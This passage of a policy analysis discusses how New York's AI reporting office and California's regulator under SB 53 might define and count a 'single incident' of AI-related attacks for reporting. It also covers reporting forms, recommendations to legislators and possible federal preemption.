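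For slower campaigns, the office could more safely use its separate power to add reporting requirements. It could require developers to report a running total of known losses whenever they connect several attacks to one group. The office would then learn about the 400 thefts without ruling that they were one incident. A developer might still object that the office was creating a duty that legislators had left out.

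The office can also influence the count through its reporting form. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the AI law, requires a report to include the reasons an incident qualifies. The office could use the form to ask which attacks the developer combined, which it left out, and why. Starting in 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any changes to the law it recommends. It could recommend a definition of "single incident", which California's yearly recommendations don't have to cover.

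Another bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* on minimum standards, would require the office to set standards for large developers' safety frameworks by July 1, 2028. Those standards could include a common method for counting foreseeable attacks, which developers would then have to use in their risk assessments, even if the meaning of the reporting duty remained unsettled.

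California's Office of Emergency Services could publish its own view of what counts as one incident, but state agencies generally can't enforce a general rule they haven't adopted through formal rulemaking. The office's narrow power to make regulations under SB 53 doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, so a binding answer would have to come from the legislature or the courts. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

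Congress could make any state's solution temporary. The June discussion draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws like those in California, New York and Illinois the most. A developer would then have to follow the federal definition, even if New York had already written a clearer one.
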